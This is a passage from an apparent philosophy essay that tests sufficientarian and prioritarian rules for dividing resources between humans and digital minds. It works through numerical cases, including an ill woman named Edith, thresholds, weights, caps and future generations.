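A prioritarian who can decide whether to create new minds also needs a critical level, c, the level of welfare at which adding a mind makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Bossert and colleagues include critical levels in their rankings and allow them to differ from the threshold. At a = 1, a new mind at level w adds a moral value of ln(w/c) and takes w/50 units, so the value per unit is

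50 × ln(w/c) / w

This is highest when w = ec (about 2.7 times c), where it equals 50/(ec). Giving the unit to a human at 100 adds 1/100, so creating digital minds is the better use of resources unless the critical level c is above about 1,839 points, more than 18 times the level of a good enough human life. Few people would set it that high. At any lower critical level, humans stay at the line however much the economy grows, because each new mind adds as much value as the one before.

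### The indifference objection

The standard complaint about sufficientarians is that they don't care how benefits are shared among people above the line. Paula Casal imagines a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. It then receives a huge donation, including spare rooms for visitors, delicious meals and the best films in the world, and the administrators arbitrarily give all of it to a few patients. Casal thinks this is unfair, but on Frankfurt's view the other patients have no ground for complaint. Corvino quotes her similar point that someone with Frankfurt's view can't prefer progressive taxes to regressive ones, even when the taxpayers are the super-rich and people who barely have enough for a decent life.

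Richard Arneson made the complaint in the subtitle of a paper, "'Good Enough' Is Not Good Enough". Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, objects that such inequalities are unfair. It is bad when some people are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, and having enough doesn't make that any fairer.

Crisp's case, in which fine wine can go to ten rich people or to 10,000 super-rich ones, supports the opposite intuition. He sees no reason to favor the rich even if the two groups were the same size.

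Temkin replies that someone can share Crisp's reaction and still care about equality. An egalitarian who also cares about total welfare can agree that 10,000 people should get the wine before ten, while still thinking that the ten have some priority. The labels may also lead us to imagine film stars who earn $20 million and $1 million a picture, and to assume that they live equally well, although Crisp stipulates that they don't. And on some measures of inequality, such as how far everyone is from the median, giving two more points to someone above the median increases inequality by the same amount whichever group they are in.

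In *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, Benbaji defends an intuition like Crisp's. He finds it implausible that Warren Buffett should get any priority for having less than Bill Gates if both are extremely well off. A critic might answer with the case of Jones and Smith, who have both led long and happy lives and need the same life-saving treatment. Either one can have ten more years, or each can have five. Giving one of them all ten seems unfair to the other. Benbaji replies that another year of life, unlike another yacht, is not a luxury, and that anyone who needs a life-saving drug is badly off now, however good their life has been.

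These examples are persuasive because the people in them are far above any reasonable line. A human at 100 in the running example has only just reached the line. Hickey (2023), in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, contrasts someone "treading water just above the threshold" with a billionaire whose wildest dreams have come true. Crisp's case therefore somewhat supports a utilitarian second stage if the line is very high, but hardly supports one if the line is modest.

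### From indifference to regressive transfers

Knight points out that the indifference objection works against Frankfurt but not against someone who puts sufficiency first and then follows another principle. Casal herself discusses such hybrids. *Why not More Equality?* mentions two, in which sufficiency constrains either a form of egalitarianism or a form of prioritarianism. The two-stage rule also ranks outcomes in which everyone has enough.

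But if that ranking is total utilitarian, it answers only part of Casal's complaint. The administrators would have to give the luxuries to the patients who would enjoy them most. If every patient gained 1 point per unit however much they already had, giving all the luxuries to a few patients would be just as good as sharing them out.

The situation is worse when the two sides gain at different rates. Suppose there are 90 digital minds, Ruth is at 120, and the other nine humans are at 100. The digital minds share the remaining 880 units and are at about 489 points each. The two-stage rule requires the state to take 20 units from Ruth and give them to the digital minds. She falls to 100, and each digital mind rises to 500. Casal complained that Frankfurt's view gives no reason to prefer progressive taxes to regressive ones. The two-stage rule goes further and requires a regressive tax here,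 since the poorer party pays and the richer one benefits.

An egalitarian second stage would reverse this transfer, because Ruth is worse off than the digital minds through no fault of her own. Equalizing would put all 100 minds at about 161 points. But when there are 4,950 digital minds living at about 9 points, they are the ones unfairly worse off, and anyone who defended Ruth's surplus on grounds of fairness would have to accept her losing it.

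### What changes at 100

Casal's remark about people who "plummet" from absolute priority to none applies fully to Ruth. Arneson objects more generally that a small change in the things that matter morally should not make a large difference to what we ought to do. Benbaji replies that this assumes its conclusion. In his view, the change from a bad life to a good one is never small, even if it takes only a little welfare to bring it about. He compares it to becoming a person. If a being counts as a person once its capacities pass a certain level, killing it is murder from then on, and nobody objects that the difference in capacities was tiny.

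Benbaji doesn't use the comparison to defend absolute priority, which he rejects because it lets a slight gain for someone just below the line outweigh huge gains for any number of people just above it.

The drop in priority also affects how people behave. If the state tops everyone up to exactly 100 and moves any surplus to digital minds, Ruth ends at 100 whatever she earns. She has no financial reason to work or to stay below the line, but she can gain by appearing to be below it. If she pretends to have an illness that halves what she gains from each unit, and officials believe her, they will give her 20 units instead of 10, and she will live at 110.

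When help comes as an all-or-nothing package, people can end up better off by staying or dropping below the line. Suppose people below the line receive home care worth 15 points and people above it receive none. Someone at 105 could give away enough to fall to 99, qualify for the care, and end up at 114. Topping each person up exactly to the line avoids this problem, but it requires officials to measure each person's welfare very precisely.

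Gambling creates a further problem if the state replaces losses quickly but collects gains slowly. Ruth could stake 5 units on a one-in-ten chance of winning 20. The bet loses 3 units on average, but she would enjoy any winnings for a while, and the first stage would replace her 5 units if she lost. Digital minds would lose 250 points as a result of that replacement.

Humans at exactly 100 are also vulnerable to small shocks. A broken heater that takes 2 units to replace lowers someone at 120 by 2 points, but someone at 100 by 20. This hardly matters if help arrives at once, because she regains her absolute priority as soon as she falls below 100. It matters a great deal if help takes a year or if the harm is permanent, as when she misses a medical treatment.

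Measuring welfare over a whole life creates the opposite danger, that somebody in trouble never falls below the line. Suppose the line is Crisp's eighty good years and Ruth has just had her eightieth. Unless later suffering subtracts from her total, she will never have a shortfall again, and even her need for food will be weighed against the needs of digital minds. Benbaji argues that anyone who will die without help is badly off now, which is another reason to judge people's present condition as well as their whole lives, as Crisp does. The guarantee would then last for a person's entire life, which could be expensive if medicine greatly extended human lives.

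### Shields's shift

Shields keeps the positive thesis but replaces the negative thesis with the shift thesis. According to *Why not More Equality?*, he rejects the negative thesis because those who hold it can't condemn some policies that demand more from the worse off than from the better off. In Hickey's exact version of the shift thesis, our reasons to benefit a person weaken as she becomes better off, but at a different rate above the line than below it.

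On a graph of how much an extra point matters at each level of welfare, a prioritarian's curve slopes down smoothly, while Shields's has a corner at the line. For example, the weight of a point might fall from 10 to 2 between levels 0 and 100, and then from 2 to 1 between 100 and 200. A point for someone at 99 then has a weight of 2.08, compared with 2 for someone at 100. The slope changes suddenly at the line but the weight doesn't, so people just above it get almost the same priority as people just below. Timmer notes that the shift thesis is compatible with lexical priority below the line but doesn't require it.

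Suppose we keep the first stage as it is and use Shields's curve in the second, for humans and digital minds alike. A unit for Ruth at 100 is then worth 2, and a unit for a digital mind above 200 is worth 50. The curve preserves equal concern without compromising the impartial stage, but it doesn't help Ruth. Her points would need a weight of more than 50 to keep her above the line, and no plausible impartial curve falls that fast between 100 and 200. The alternative is to give human points extra weight because they are human, but that gives up equal concern at the second stage.

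### More than one line

On a multi-threshold view, there are several lines, and it is more urgent to lift people above the lower ones. Benbaji defends a version in which a benefit matters more if the person who receives it is below more of the lines. The size of the benefit and the number of people also count, and no line has absolute priority. One line might separate lives that are not worth living from lives that are merely bad, and a higher one might separate bad lives from good ones.

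Between two neighbouring lines, Benbaji gives the worse off no priority. He imagines two people in severe pain, Alice with five years left to live and Bob with three, and a medicine that could give either of them one happy year free of pain. Bob is worse off, but Benbaji sees no reason to prefer him, since Alice has to bear her pain for longer. (He admits that many people would choose Bob.)

A second line for humans at 150 would give Ruth a further claim. Suppose human points between 100 and 150 have a fixed extra weight. With these numbers, a weight below 50 changes nothing, because digital minds still get every unit and humans stay at 100. If the weight is above 50, humans get everything they need to reach 150, and digital minds lose as much as they would with a single line at 150. If the second line also covered digital minds, Ruth would usually lose again, because a population that copies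 itself will often have many members below it.

Robert Huseby separates the line that people most urgently need to reach from a much higher level, N. As Hickey explains, justice is not concerned with anyone above N, and everyone below N has absolute priority over everyone above it. A person just above the lower line therefore still has strong claims. But if N is 200 and applies only to humans, raising every human to N uses all 1,000 units, as it would with a satiation line, and the second stage never begins. If N applies to all minds, free copying can ensure that somebody is always below it.

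Widerquist foresaw the general difficulty and warns that sufficientarians must be prepared for their upper line to become a maximum, wherever they draw it. Timmer's version has several lines with finite weights, but it is more relevant to priority below the line. Cholewa, in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, also arrives at two thresholds after testing how our reactions to Crisp's example change as its details change.

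Hickey suggests adding a different kind of upper limit, based on limitarianism, Ingrid Robeyns's term for the view that nobody should have too much. Suppose the running example has 90 digital minds and a limit of 200 points for each. Together they can use only 360 units, which leaves 540 more for humans and raises them to 154 points. The digital minds lose 27,000 points in total. But 225 digital minds at the limit would use all 900 units, so the limit gives humans a surplus only if something also limits copying.

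### The umbel view

The newest multi-threshold theory is the umbel view, which Nielsen (2025) presents in *Multiple Threshold Sufficientarianism*, a chapter of a book that Cambridge University Press published online in December 2025. He named it after a type of flower cluster in which several stalks spread out from one point. The view combines Shields's shifts, Huseby's idea of lines one above another, and the separate areas of life that Nielsen and Axelsen defended earlier. In the book as a whole, Nielsen uses eight such areas, or spheres.

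Nielsen gives absolute priority to basic needs. People whose basic needs are met can still have too little in any of the spheres. He thinks the spheres are incommensurable, so there is often no definite answer about which shortfall should come first. Inequality stops mattering completely if and only if nobody is below any relevant threshold.

This would help Ruth if she had met her basic needs but lacked, say, political influence. She would still have a claim of justice, which she would not have if the only line were set at basic needs. The effect on the impartial stage depends on when that stage begins. If every human must first have enough in all eight spheres, digital minds may wait a very long time. If it begins once humans have met their basic needs, somebody has to compare Ruth's missing influence with the interests of digital minds. Total utilitarians need a single scale for that comparison,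 and Nielsen denies that there is one.

### Priority that tapers off

Human interests could also keep some extra weight just above the line and lose it gradually. Suppose the weight of a human point falls linearly from 99 at level 100 to 1 at level 150, while a digital mind's point always has a weight of 1. The human weight reaches 50 at level 125, so humans stop receiving units there. They take 250 more units and gain 250 points, while digital minds lose 12,500 points.

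Priority still drops at the line, from absolute to 99. The surplus also depends on how efficient digital minds are. If they gained 100 points per unit instead of 50, a weight of 99 would no longer be enough, and humans would go back to exactly 100. A curve that rises without limit close to the line solves both problems. One example gives a human point above the line a weight of

1 + 245/√(w − 100)

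where w is her level of welfare. Humans still stop at 125 when digital minds gain 50 points per unit, but they stop at about 106 when digital minds gain 100. The surplus shrinks as digital minds become more efficient, but it never disappears entirely.

Tapering handles the plummeting objection better than a second line does, because priority never changes suddenly. But it extends the preference for humans into the stage that was supposed to be impartial. If a human at 110 and a digital mind at 130 exchanged levels, a total utilitarian would consider the two outcomes equally good, but the exchange would be an improvement under the tapered rule. Defenders would have to justify favouring humans who already have enough, and the arguments for a human guarantee are much weaker in their case.

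### Safety margins and existing holdings

A safety margin has the narrower purpose of keeping people from falling below 100. Suppose each of ten humans has a one-in-ten chance each year of losing 2 units. Giving all ten 2 spare units takes 20 units and deprives digital minds of 1,000 points of welfare. A shared fund of 6 units could cover three losses in the same year. If the losses are independent, that is enough in almost 99 years out of 100, and the fund withholds only 300 points' worth of welfare from digital minds. Covering a disaster that hit everyone at once would take the full 20 units.

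Giving the margin lexical priority would make it excessive. Raising the fund from 6 units to 8 cuts the chance of running out from about 1.3 percent to 0.2 percent. If any reduction in the risk of human shortfall outranks every interest of digital minds, the fund has to keep growing as long as some risk remains. A workable margin therefore requires people to accept a small risk to humans for the sake of digital minds. Such a margin takes few resources from the impartial stage and doesn't require human welfare to count for more once people are safe.

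Another way to protect Ruth is to let her keep the 30 units because they are already hers, and apply the rule only to resources that nobody owns yet. Many people who accept a duty to share new wealth would still object to the state taking someone's savings because a machine would enjoy them more. If Ruth is the only human with more than 10 units, protecting her holdings leaves digital minds with 1,000 fewer points.

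Digital minds lose much more if humans own everything when the rule takes effect. Suppose each of the ten humans starts with 100 units and lives at 190 points. Protecting these holdings leaves nothing for digital minds at first. Once the economy grows to 10,000 units, digital minds receive the 9,000 new ones, and their welfare is 9 percent lower than under the original rule. At a million units, it is only 0.09 percent lower. Protecting holdings therefore greatly reduces digital minds' welfare in a stagnant economy but only slightly in a fast-growing one.

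This kind of protection can be formally impartial, since it could also cover a digital mind's property, but it favours whoever owns things at the start. It also preserves inequality among humans. If one human owns 910 units and the other nine own 10 each, she lives at 1,000 points and they live at 100, even if the economy later grows a thousandfold. That is close to the unfairness Casal described in the hospital case. If owners still die, ending the protection at their death would limit both problems.

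## The cost of absolute priority below the line

Edith, one of the ten humans in the running example, is ill. Ten units of resources bring each of the other nine to 100 points, but Edith only to 99. A treatment would give her the last point, but it would use all 900 remaining units. Those units could instead give digital minds 45,000 points, enough for 450 of them to live as well as a human at the line. The two-stage rule requires the treatment because it reduces the human shortfall from 1 point to zero.

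Knight's excessiveness objection is that sufficientarians demand too much when they give absolute priority to people below a line. Choosing a better principle for people who have enough doesn't answer it. In Edith's case, digital minds would still get nothing, whatever principle the second stage followed.

### Knight's four cases

Knight sets the line at 100 and compares two worlds with the same two people. In the first they are at 200 and 99, and in the second they are both at 100. Anyone who gives reaching the line absolute priority has to prefer the second world, even though one person loses 100 points so that the other can gain 1. Knight points out that these sufficientarians can't appeal to the second world's perfect equality, which may make it look attractive, because on their view equality doesn't count while anyone is below the line.

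The number of people who lose makes no difference either. Suppose ten people are at 200 and one is at 99, and the alternative is to have all eleven at 100. Absolute priority favours the alternative, and would still favour it if ten billion people stood to lose instead of ten.

Edith's case combines these two problems. The people in Knight's examples lose 100 points in one case and 1,000 in the other for the sake of a single point, whereas digital minds lose 45,000 in Edith's case. The loss has no upper limit. If there were a million units and Edith's treatment took 999,900 of them, digital minds would lose almost 50 million points.

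Defenders of absolute priority reply that adding up small gains can also lead to terrible conclusions. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a man is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and we can rescue him only by interrupting the broadcast of the World Cup final. Most people think we should rescue him, however many millions are watching. Knight responds with the example of an airport that could replace its shabbiest terminal. The ten million passengers who use it each year would gain only shorter queues and pleasanter surroundings, but a handful of construction workers would probably be seriously injured. Knight thinks it is permissible to replace the terminal, and suspects that the transmitter case misleads us because we can picture the victim but not the viewers.

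Someone can side with the man in the transmitter room without siding with Edith. If the 900 units would have raised 450 digital minds from 0 to 100, each of those minds loses a hundred times as much as Edith gains. The objection to adding up trivial gains applies only if the units would have been spread thinly over a huge number of minds.

Knight's next case concerns responsibility and desert. Half the population, the saints, work tirelessly in useful jobs. The other half, the sinners, are just as able but lounge around or even burn down their own houses. The saints deserve 200 points each and the sinners 90. We can give the saints 200 and the sinners 99, or the saints 100 and the sinners 200. Absolute priority favours the second option, which gives the saints half of what they deserve and the sinners more than twice what they deserve. The two-stage rule favours the same kind of outcome if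 Edith is at 99 because she burned down her own house and digital minds earned the 900 units through their work. We could limit the guarantee to people who fall short through bad luck, but Knight notes the objection that such views are harsh, because they can abandon people whose own choices have ruined them.

The last case has three people, who can be at either 200, 200 and 99 or 300, 100 and 100. Absolute priority favours the second option. One person gains a point, but another loses half of what she had, and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, roughly doubles. Something similar could happen among digital minds if only one of them knows how to treat Edith and it demands all 900 units as its fee. If it refuses to take less, the rule favours paying, and every other digital mind gets nothing. Anyone who controls something a human needs to reach the line could demand everything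 that remains, and so could anyone who is able to push a human below it.

Sufficientarians have tried to avoid such cases. Those who measure capabilities deny that a single scale can capture how well someone lives, but Knight argues that this makes matters worse. If a good enough life requires ten capabilities, there are ten lines that a person can narrowly miss. Crisp gives absolute priority only to nontrivial benefits, so he might say that Edith's one point doesn't qualify. Knight finds it implausible that a benefit with almost no weight could outweigh everything else if it were minutely larger. It is also unclear how to count benefits that come in stages, since fifty points of help might arrive in a hundred trivial steps of half a point.

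### Humans who can never reach the line

The incurably ill woman described earlier, whom nobody can help at all, causes little trouble for the two-stage rule under most shortfall measures. The difficult case is a person whom we can always help a little more but can never bring to the line. Suppose Edith's illness is more serious, so that her first ten units bring her only to 50. If she then receives x extra units, her shortfall is

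s = 5,000 / (100 + x)

Each extra unit reduces her shortfall, but no number of units removes it. The table shows what happens if she receives all the units left after each human has received ten.

| Total resources | Extra units for Edith | Her remaining shortfall | Points digital minds lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 5 | 45,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 0.5 | 495,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,900 | 0.005 | 49,995,000 |

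If the rule measures total shortfall or gives priority to the worst off, the first stage never ends, and digital minds receive nothing however rich the world becomes. Counting the number of people below the line has the opposite problem, because a total utilitarian second stage gives digital minds even the ten units that would have brought her to 50.

The standard view promises people enough, or as close to it as possible, which should cover people like Edith. But Timmer (2022), in *Weighted sufficientarianisms*, points out that this promise combines two aims, getting people to the line and getting them as close to it as possible, without settling how they relate. If we pursue closeness whenever we can't bring everybody to the line, a single incurable person makes it irrelevant in itself how many others reach the line. If we instead bring as many people as possible to the line and only then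 help the rest, we face the inverted priority objection. Timmer rejects both views and gives each aim a finite weight against the other. This is a sensible way to compare human claims, but it doesn't help digital minds if both aims still have absolute priority over their interests.

Strict priority can also use up all resources when nobody is ill, as with the safety fund that has to keep growing while any risk remains. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2023), in *Ex-post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, extend sufficientarianism to risky choices by multiplying shortfalls by their probabilities and giving the expected total lexical priority. In the simplest version, a one-in-a-million chance that a human will fall 10 points short adds 0.00001 points to the total, and removing that chance would justify spending all 900 units. They also prove that absolute priority is incompatible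 with ranking risky options by the expected value of a single measure of social welfare, if a riskless gain that harms nobody always counts as an improvement. Roughly, each possible level of shortfall would need its own stretch of the number line, and there are too many levels to fit. Lee-Stronach (2020), in *Moral priorities under risk*, discusses a similar critique of moral theories that give some considerations absolute priority over others. We could ignore risks below some small probability, but somebody would have to choose that probability, and many individually negligible risks can add up to a serious one.

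### Digital minds in severe distress

In the cases considered so far, the digital minds that lose out to Edith miss a good life, but some might be in agony. Shulman and Bostrom mention the possibility of misery beyond anything humans can experience. They suggest that human pain can be more intense than human pleasure because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or sexual encounter can improve those chances nearly as much. Engineered minds needn't have the same limits on pain or pleasure.

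Suppose a level below zero means a life so bad that it would be better not to live it. Ninety digital minds are at −500, and ten units would bring each up to zero. The 900 units could end the agony of all 90, or they could lift Edith from 99 to 100. Under the two-stage rule, Edith gets them. She would get them even if the second stage were devoted entirely to relieving suffering, because the first stage would still take priority.

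The rule can also favour causing such suffering. Suppose a company finds that its digital workers produce slightly more when tormented, and that the extra output would bring a human from 99 to 100. The first stage then favours tormenting them, however many workers there are.

Bostrom and Shulman would not accept this, because they think nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment. They also worry that people could create, imprison and severely mistreat digital minds inside a computer without anyone noticing, and they propose protective services like those that guard against child abuse. A defender of the two-stage rule could treat protection from torment as a right, and use the rule only to divide resources in ways that respect it. That right would stop the company, but it would not provide resources for minds already suffering. The rule also would not fund the protective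 services while any human was even slightly below the line, unless funding them helped humans too.

The two-stage rule is therefore very hard to defend without a prior guarantee against severe suffering for every mind. With that guarantee, society would first relieve severe suffering wherever it occurred, then bring humans to the line, and then allocate the rest with equal concern. If severe suffering begins below −100, each of the 90 digital minds needs eight units, or 720 in all. The remaining 280 units are enough for the ordinary guarantee of ten units per human, but not for Edith's treatment.

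Copying threatens this arrangement too. If somebody made 125 such minds, relieving their suffering would take all 1,000 units. Starving humans would also suffer severely, so they would have claims at the same stage, but a unit would relieve much more suffering if given to a digital mind.

However, software can be suspended. If pausing and storing a mind took a hundredth of a unit, 1,000 units could stop the suffering of 100,000 minds. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving copies of early AI systems so that people can compensate them later, when intense safety measures are no longer necessary. A suspended mind could also wait until there were enough resources to give it a decent life. Suspension may wrong a mind that wants to keep living, but it is probably better than leaving the mind in agony, and it takes far fewer resources than guaranteeing every mind a good enough life.

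A guarantee against severe suffering is more urgent than a guarantee of a good enough life, but its priority also needs a limit. If that priority were absolute, slightly easing one mind's severe suffering would come before feeding all the humans who were hungry but not suffering severely. And if every probability of suffering counted, a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of being in agony could come before them too.

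### Setting the line low

One could defend absolute priority by reserving it for the most urgent needs. If the line is at 50, Edith has no special claim at 99, and digital minds can have the 900 units. But a total utilitarian second stage would then leave every human at 50.

The same problem arises when the line is lowered to 50. Suppose one human is stuck at 49 and can reach 50 only with a treatment. Bringing humans to the line takes 50 units in all, which leaves 950. If the treatment uses all 950, the rule still requires it, and digital minds lose 47,500 points, more than they lost in Edith's case.

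A defender can reply that people owe more to someone in real hardship than to someone who has nearly everything a good life requires. This is a strong reason to help a person at 10, but a weaker reason to spend everything on the last point below 50. That point is perhaps more urgent than the last point below 100, but it is not infinitely more urgent than any gain above the line. A low line may make extreme cases less common, because basic food and clean water take few resources to provide, but it doesn't limit the resources that the remaining cases can require. The designer of the rule has to defend both 50 as an acceptable standard of living for humans and spending 950 units on a single point.

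### Giving the line a finite weight

Knight suggests that sufficientarians give up lexical priority. On the weighted view Knight outlines, a distribution is more just the closer it comes to providing enough, the more it raises the total and benefits the worse off, and the better it reflects what people are responsible for. Any of these aims can outweigh another if the stakes are high enough.

In a simplified version, each human point below the line counts as k points and each digital point counts as one. (If digital points below the line also counted k times, the extra weight would often cancel out.) Edith's treatment is worthwhile only if k is above 45,000. In ordinary cases, a unit gives 10 points to a human below the line or 50 to digital minds, so humans come first as long as k is above 5. If k is between 5 and 45,000, then, the other nine humans reach the line and Edith doesn't get the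 treatment.

The exact weight matters more for less extreme treatments. If k is 100, society should spend up to two units to give a human one point, and if k is 1,000, up to 20. A weight of 1,000 also limits the incurable version of Edith to about 216 extra units. She lives at about 84, and digital minds get the other 684 units.

Knight warns that an unsuitable weight can bring the original problem back. If each point below the line counts as 101 and each point above it as 1, two people at 200 and 99 have a combined moral value of 20,199:

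(100 × 1) + (199 × 101) = 20,199

Two people at 100 have a value of 200 × 101, or 20,200. The weighted view then gives the same result as absolute priority, by a margin of one.

A finite weight also leaves humans without a firm guarantee. If digital minds came to gain 5,000 points per unit instead of 50, humans would come first only if their weight, k, were above 500. A weight of 100, which seemed generous before, would leave them with nothing. The designer could let the weight rise in proportion to digital minds' efficiency. This would in effect fix how many units society is willing to use to gain one human point, however much good those units could do elsewhere.

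### Absolute priority over the very well off

Timmer (2024), in *Intergenerational Justice and Freedom from Deprivation*, thinks that merely giving extra weight to deprived people's gains protects them too little. In Timmer's example, one point for a deprived person counts as much as 100 points for affluent people, so 101 affluent people gaining a point each would outweigh the deprived person's gain. A digital population that can copy itself could always supply enough beneficiaries to do the same, whatever weight the designer chose.

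Timmer's alternative, in the reply to Knight, has two lines. The lower one might be the level at which people can meet their basic needs, and the upper one the level at which they have more than enough for a very good life. Helping people below the lower line has absolute priority over helping people above the upper one. It gets only extra weight when compared with helping people between the lines, so a large enough gain for them can outweigh it.

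The 2024 paper applies this structure to different generations and calls it semi-strong sufficientarianism. Timmer sets the lower line at 10 and the upper line at 100, then compares three outcomes for one person in one generation and billions of people in another.

| Outcome | One person | Each of billions of people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 10,000 |
| C | 10 | 100 |

B is better than A because billions of people gain so much between 10 and 100. But C is better than B, so billions of people should each give up 9,900 points to give one person a single point. Timmer accepts this as a reasonable consequence of taking deprivation seriously.

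In the reply to Knight, Timmer adds that such choices hardly ever arise. Only about 295,000 people had a net worth above $30 million in 2020, so if the upper line is near that level of wealth, there are not billions of people above it who could lose anything. That is a fair answer for human societies today, but it is much less reassuring if super-beneficiaries exist, because a great many of them could be living extremely well, and they could have used every unit spent on a human.

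To apply the view to Edith's case, suppose the lower line is at 100 and protects only humans, while the upper line is at 500 and applies to everyone. Suppose also that each point a human gains below the lower line counts as much as 10,000 other points gained below the upper line. If the 900 units would otherwise go to 90 digital minds starting at zero, each would rise to exactly 500. All 45,000 points would count against Edith's treatment, so she wouldn't get it. If the units would otherwise go to only nine digital minds, each would rise to 5,000, but only the first 500 points per mind would count. That makes 4,500 points in all, so Edith would get her treatment. The view therefore protects humans better against a few very rich digital minds than against a large population of modest ones, and digital minds could get around that protection by copying themselves.

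Timmer says that the gap between the lines should be neither too small nor too large. If the upper line were at 101, human claims would again have absolute priority over nearly everything. If it were at a million, even digital minds that lived extraordinarily well could compete with humans who lacked basic necessities.

Combining the two kinds of priority can also produce a cycle, in which every option is worse than another. Suppose the 900 units could give Edith one point, 90 poor digital minds a total of 45,000 points below the upper line, or a few rich and exceptionally efficient digital minds a total of 180,000 points above it. Edith's point again has a weight of 10,000, and points for the poor minds count double. Helping the poor minds is then better than helping Edith, by 90,000 to 10,000. Helping the rich minds is better than helping the poor ones, by 180,000 to 90,000, because the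 poor have only weighted priority over them. But helping Edith is better than helping the rich minds, because her claim has absolute priority over theirs.

Timmer mentions one way to understand absolute priority that could help: a reason to relieve deprivation silences any conflicting reason to help the affluent, so that the second reason no longer counts. We would then ignore the rich minds and give the units to the poor ones as long as Edith's treatment was available. If the treatment became unavailable, we would have to give the units to the rich minds instead, even though we had already decided against the treatment. That may be tolerable in a single decision, but the rule would no longer rank options in a fixed order.

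### Capping the first stage

Rawls suggested that a society's other essential spending limits the share of its output that it spends on medical needs. Knight mentions this as a possible relative of weighted sufficientarianism, although Rawls was interpreting his own principles of justice and was not a sufficientarian. A cap on the first stage applies the same idea directly.

If humans can receive at most 20 percent of all resources at this stage, they get up to 200 of the 1,000 units. The ordinary guarantee takes 100, and the remaining 100 aren't enough for Edith's treatment. She could have it once total resources reached 5,000 units, because the cap would then be 1,000. The treatment would then lower digital minds' welfare from 245,000 points to 200,000, a large loss that would still leave them most of their welfare.

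Like any fixed share, a percentage cap can leave humans with too little when resources shrink. If the total fell to 400 units, humans could have only 80. The designer could avoid this by exempting each human's first ten units from the cap.

Society could instead cap the number of units it will spend to give a human one point. At a cap of 20 units, it would refuse Edith's treatment but still provide the ordinary guarantee, which takes a tenth of a unit per point. At digital minds' present efficiency, this cap is the same as a weight of 1,000. But total spending would still be unlimited. If all ten humans were 5 points short, and each point took 18 units to provide, every treatment would fall under the cap and together they would use up all 900 units. A society that wanted to be sure of leaving something for digital minds would need to cap the total as well.

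Caps at least end the first stage when somebody can never reach the line. With the 20 percent cap, the incurable version of Edith gets 100 extra units and lives at 75. With the cap of 20 units per point, she lives at about 84.

### Choosing and defending a number

Each version requires the designer to choose something that affects whether Edith gets the treatment that would take her from 99 to 100.

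| Version | Does Edith get the 900-unit treatment? | What the designer has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute priority below 100 | Yes | The line |
| Absolute priority below 50 | No, but a human at 49 could get one that takes 950 units | A line low enough to be urgent and high enough to live at |
| Crisp's exception for trivial benefits | Only if one point is not trivial | The smallest benefit that counts |
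| Knight's weighted view, simplified | Only if the weight is above 45,000 | The line and the weight |
| Timmer's two lines | It depends on how the 900 units would be shared among digital minds | Both lines and the weights |
| Cap on the human share | At 20 percent, once there are 5,000 units | The line and the percentage |
| Cap on units per point | Only if the cap is at least 900 | The line and the cap |

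Knight argues that a weighted view requires more of these choices than its rivals. A prioritarian has to choose one function that turns welfare into moral value, such as the square root, and a sufficientarian with absolute priority has to choose a line. A weighted sufficientarian has to choose both, and also decide how much reaching the line matters compared with the benefits the function measures. Knight doesn't consider this objection decisive and calls the weighted view promising.

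Timmer concedes that several lines need more justification than one, but replies that views with several lines are already familiar, so we can use existing accounts to decide where the lines should be. This answers only part of the objection, because an account of basic needs may help us decide where to put the lower line, but not whether a point below it is worth ten points above it or ten thousand. The 2024 paper leaves these weights open.

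The weight doesn't need to be very precise in Edith's case. People who favour a weight of 10 and people who favour 10,000 will both bring the other nine humans to the line and refuse Edith the 900-unit treatment. They will disagree about a treatment that takes 20 units for each point gained, much as people disagree about expensive drugs in public health systems today.

Prioritarianism needs fewer choices, but it doesn't give humans the protection the two-stage rule was designed to provide. If we divide 1,000 units among ten humans and 90 digital minds to maximise the sum of the square roots of their welfare, each human gets about 2.2 units and has a welfare of about 22 points, while each digital mind has a welfare of about 543.

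## Future humans, uploads and replacement

So far the guarantee has protected the same ten humans. But humans die and have children, and some may one day copy their minds onto computers. Anyone designing the two-stage rule to last for centuries has to decide which of these later beings it covers, and whether it matters that humans continue to exist.

### Everyone who will ever live, or everyone alive now

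Suppose the guarantee covers every human who will ever live, and society has 1,000 units to divide at any one time, enough to keep at most 100 humans at the line. A population of ten humans growing by 2 percent a year reaches 100 after about 116 years, which leaves nothing for digital minds. Economic growth can prevent this. If resources grow by 3 percent a year, the guarantee's share falls from 10 percent to about 3 percent over the same period. But if resources stop growing and the population doesn't, the guarantee eventually uses up all the resources.

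The result is worse if the 1,000 units are a stock that nobody can replenish. Even a constant population of ten uses it up in ten generations. If humanity could last that long, every unit given to a digital mind today would eventually leave some future human without enough, so digital minds could never have any. A society that covers all future humans therefore needs limits on both human births and the creation of digital minds, or a limit on how far into the future the guarantee applies.

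Covering only the humans alive today avoids this, but it leaves their children born later to compete with super-beneficiaries. If a unit of resources gives a hungry child 10 points of welfare and a digital mind 50, a total utilitarian second stage gives the child nothing. Her parents could feed her from their own guarantee, but they would then fall below the line and the state would have to top them up again. She would in effect live on her parents' claim, which an orphan could not do.

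Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which people alive now can conserve the environment or exploit it, and their decision changes which people are born later.

| Choice | Each person alive now | Each future person |
|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 100 | 100 |
| Exploit | 110 | 50 |

Exploiting harms no particular person, because the future people at 50 would not otherwise have existed. But a guarantee for all future humans rules out exploiting, since it leaves each of them 50 points short. If the guarantee covers only people alive now, neither choice leaves a shortfall, so the choice depends on the second stage. If there are as many future people as present ones, conserving produces 40 more points for each pair of one present and one future person. Exploiting would be better if it gave digital minds just one extra unit per pair.

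### The no-humans loophole

The first stage minimises total human shortfall, so it can favour having no children. Suppose the next generation would consist of ten humans, nine at 100 and one who, like Edith, can't get beyond 99. Their total shortfall would be 1 point, whereas it would be zero if nobody had children.

The rule would favour an end to births even if all ten were certain to reach the line. Human shortfall would be zero whether or not they were born, and a total utilitarian second stage would favour giving their 100 units to digital minds, who would get 5,000 points from them, compared with 1,000 for the ten humans.

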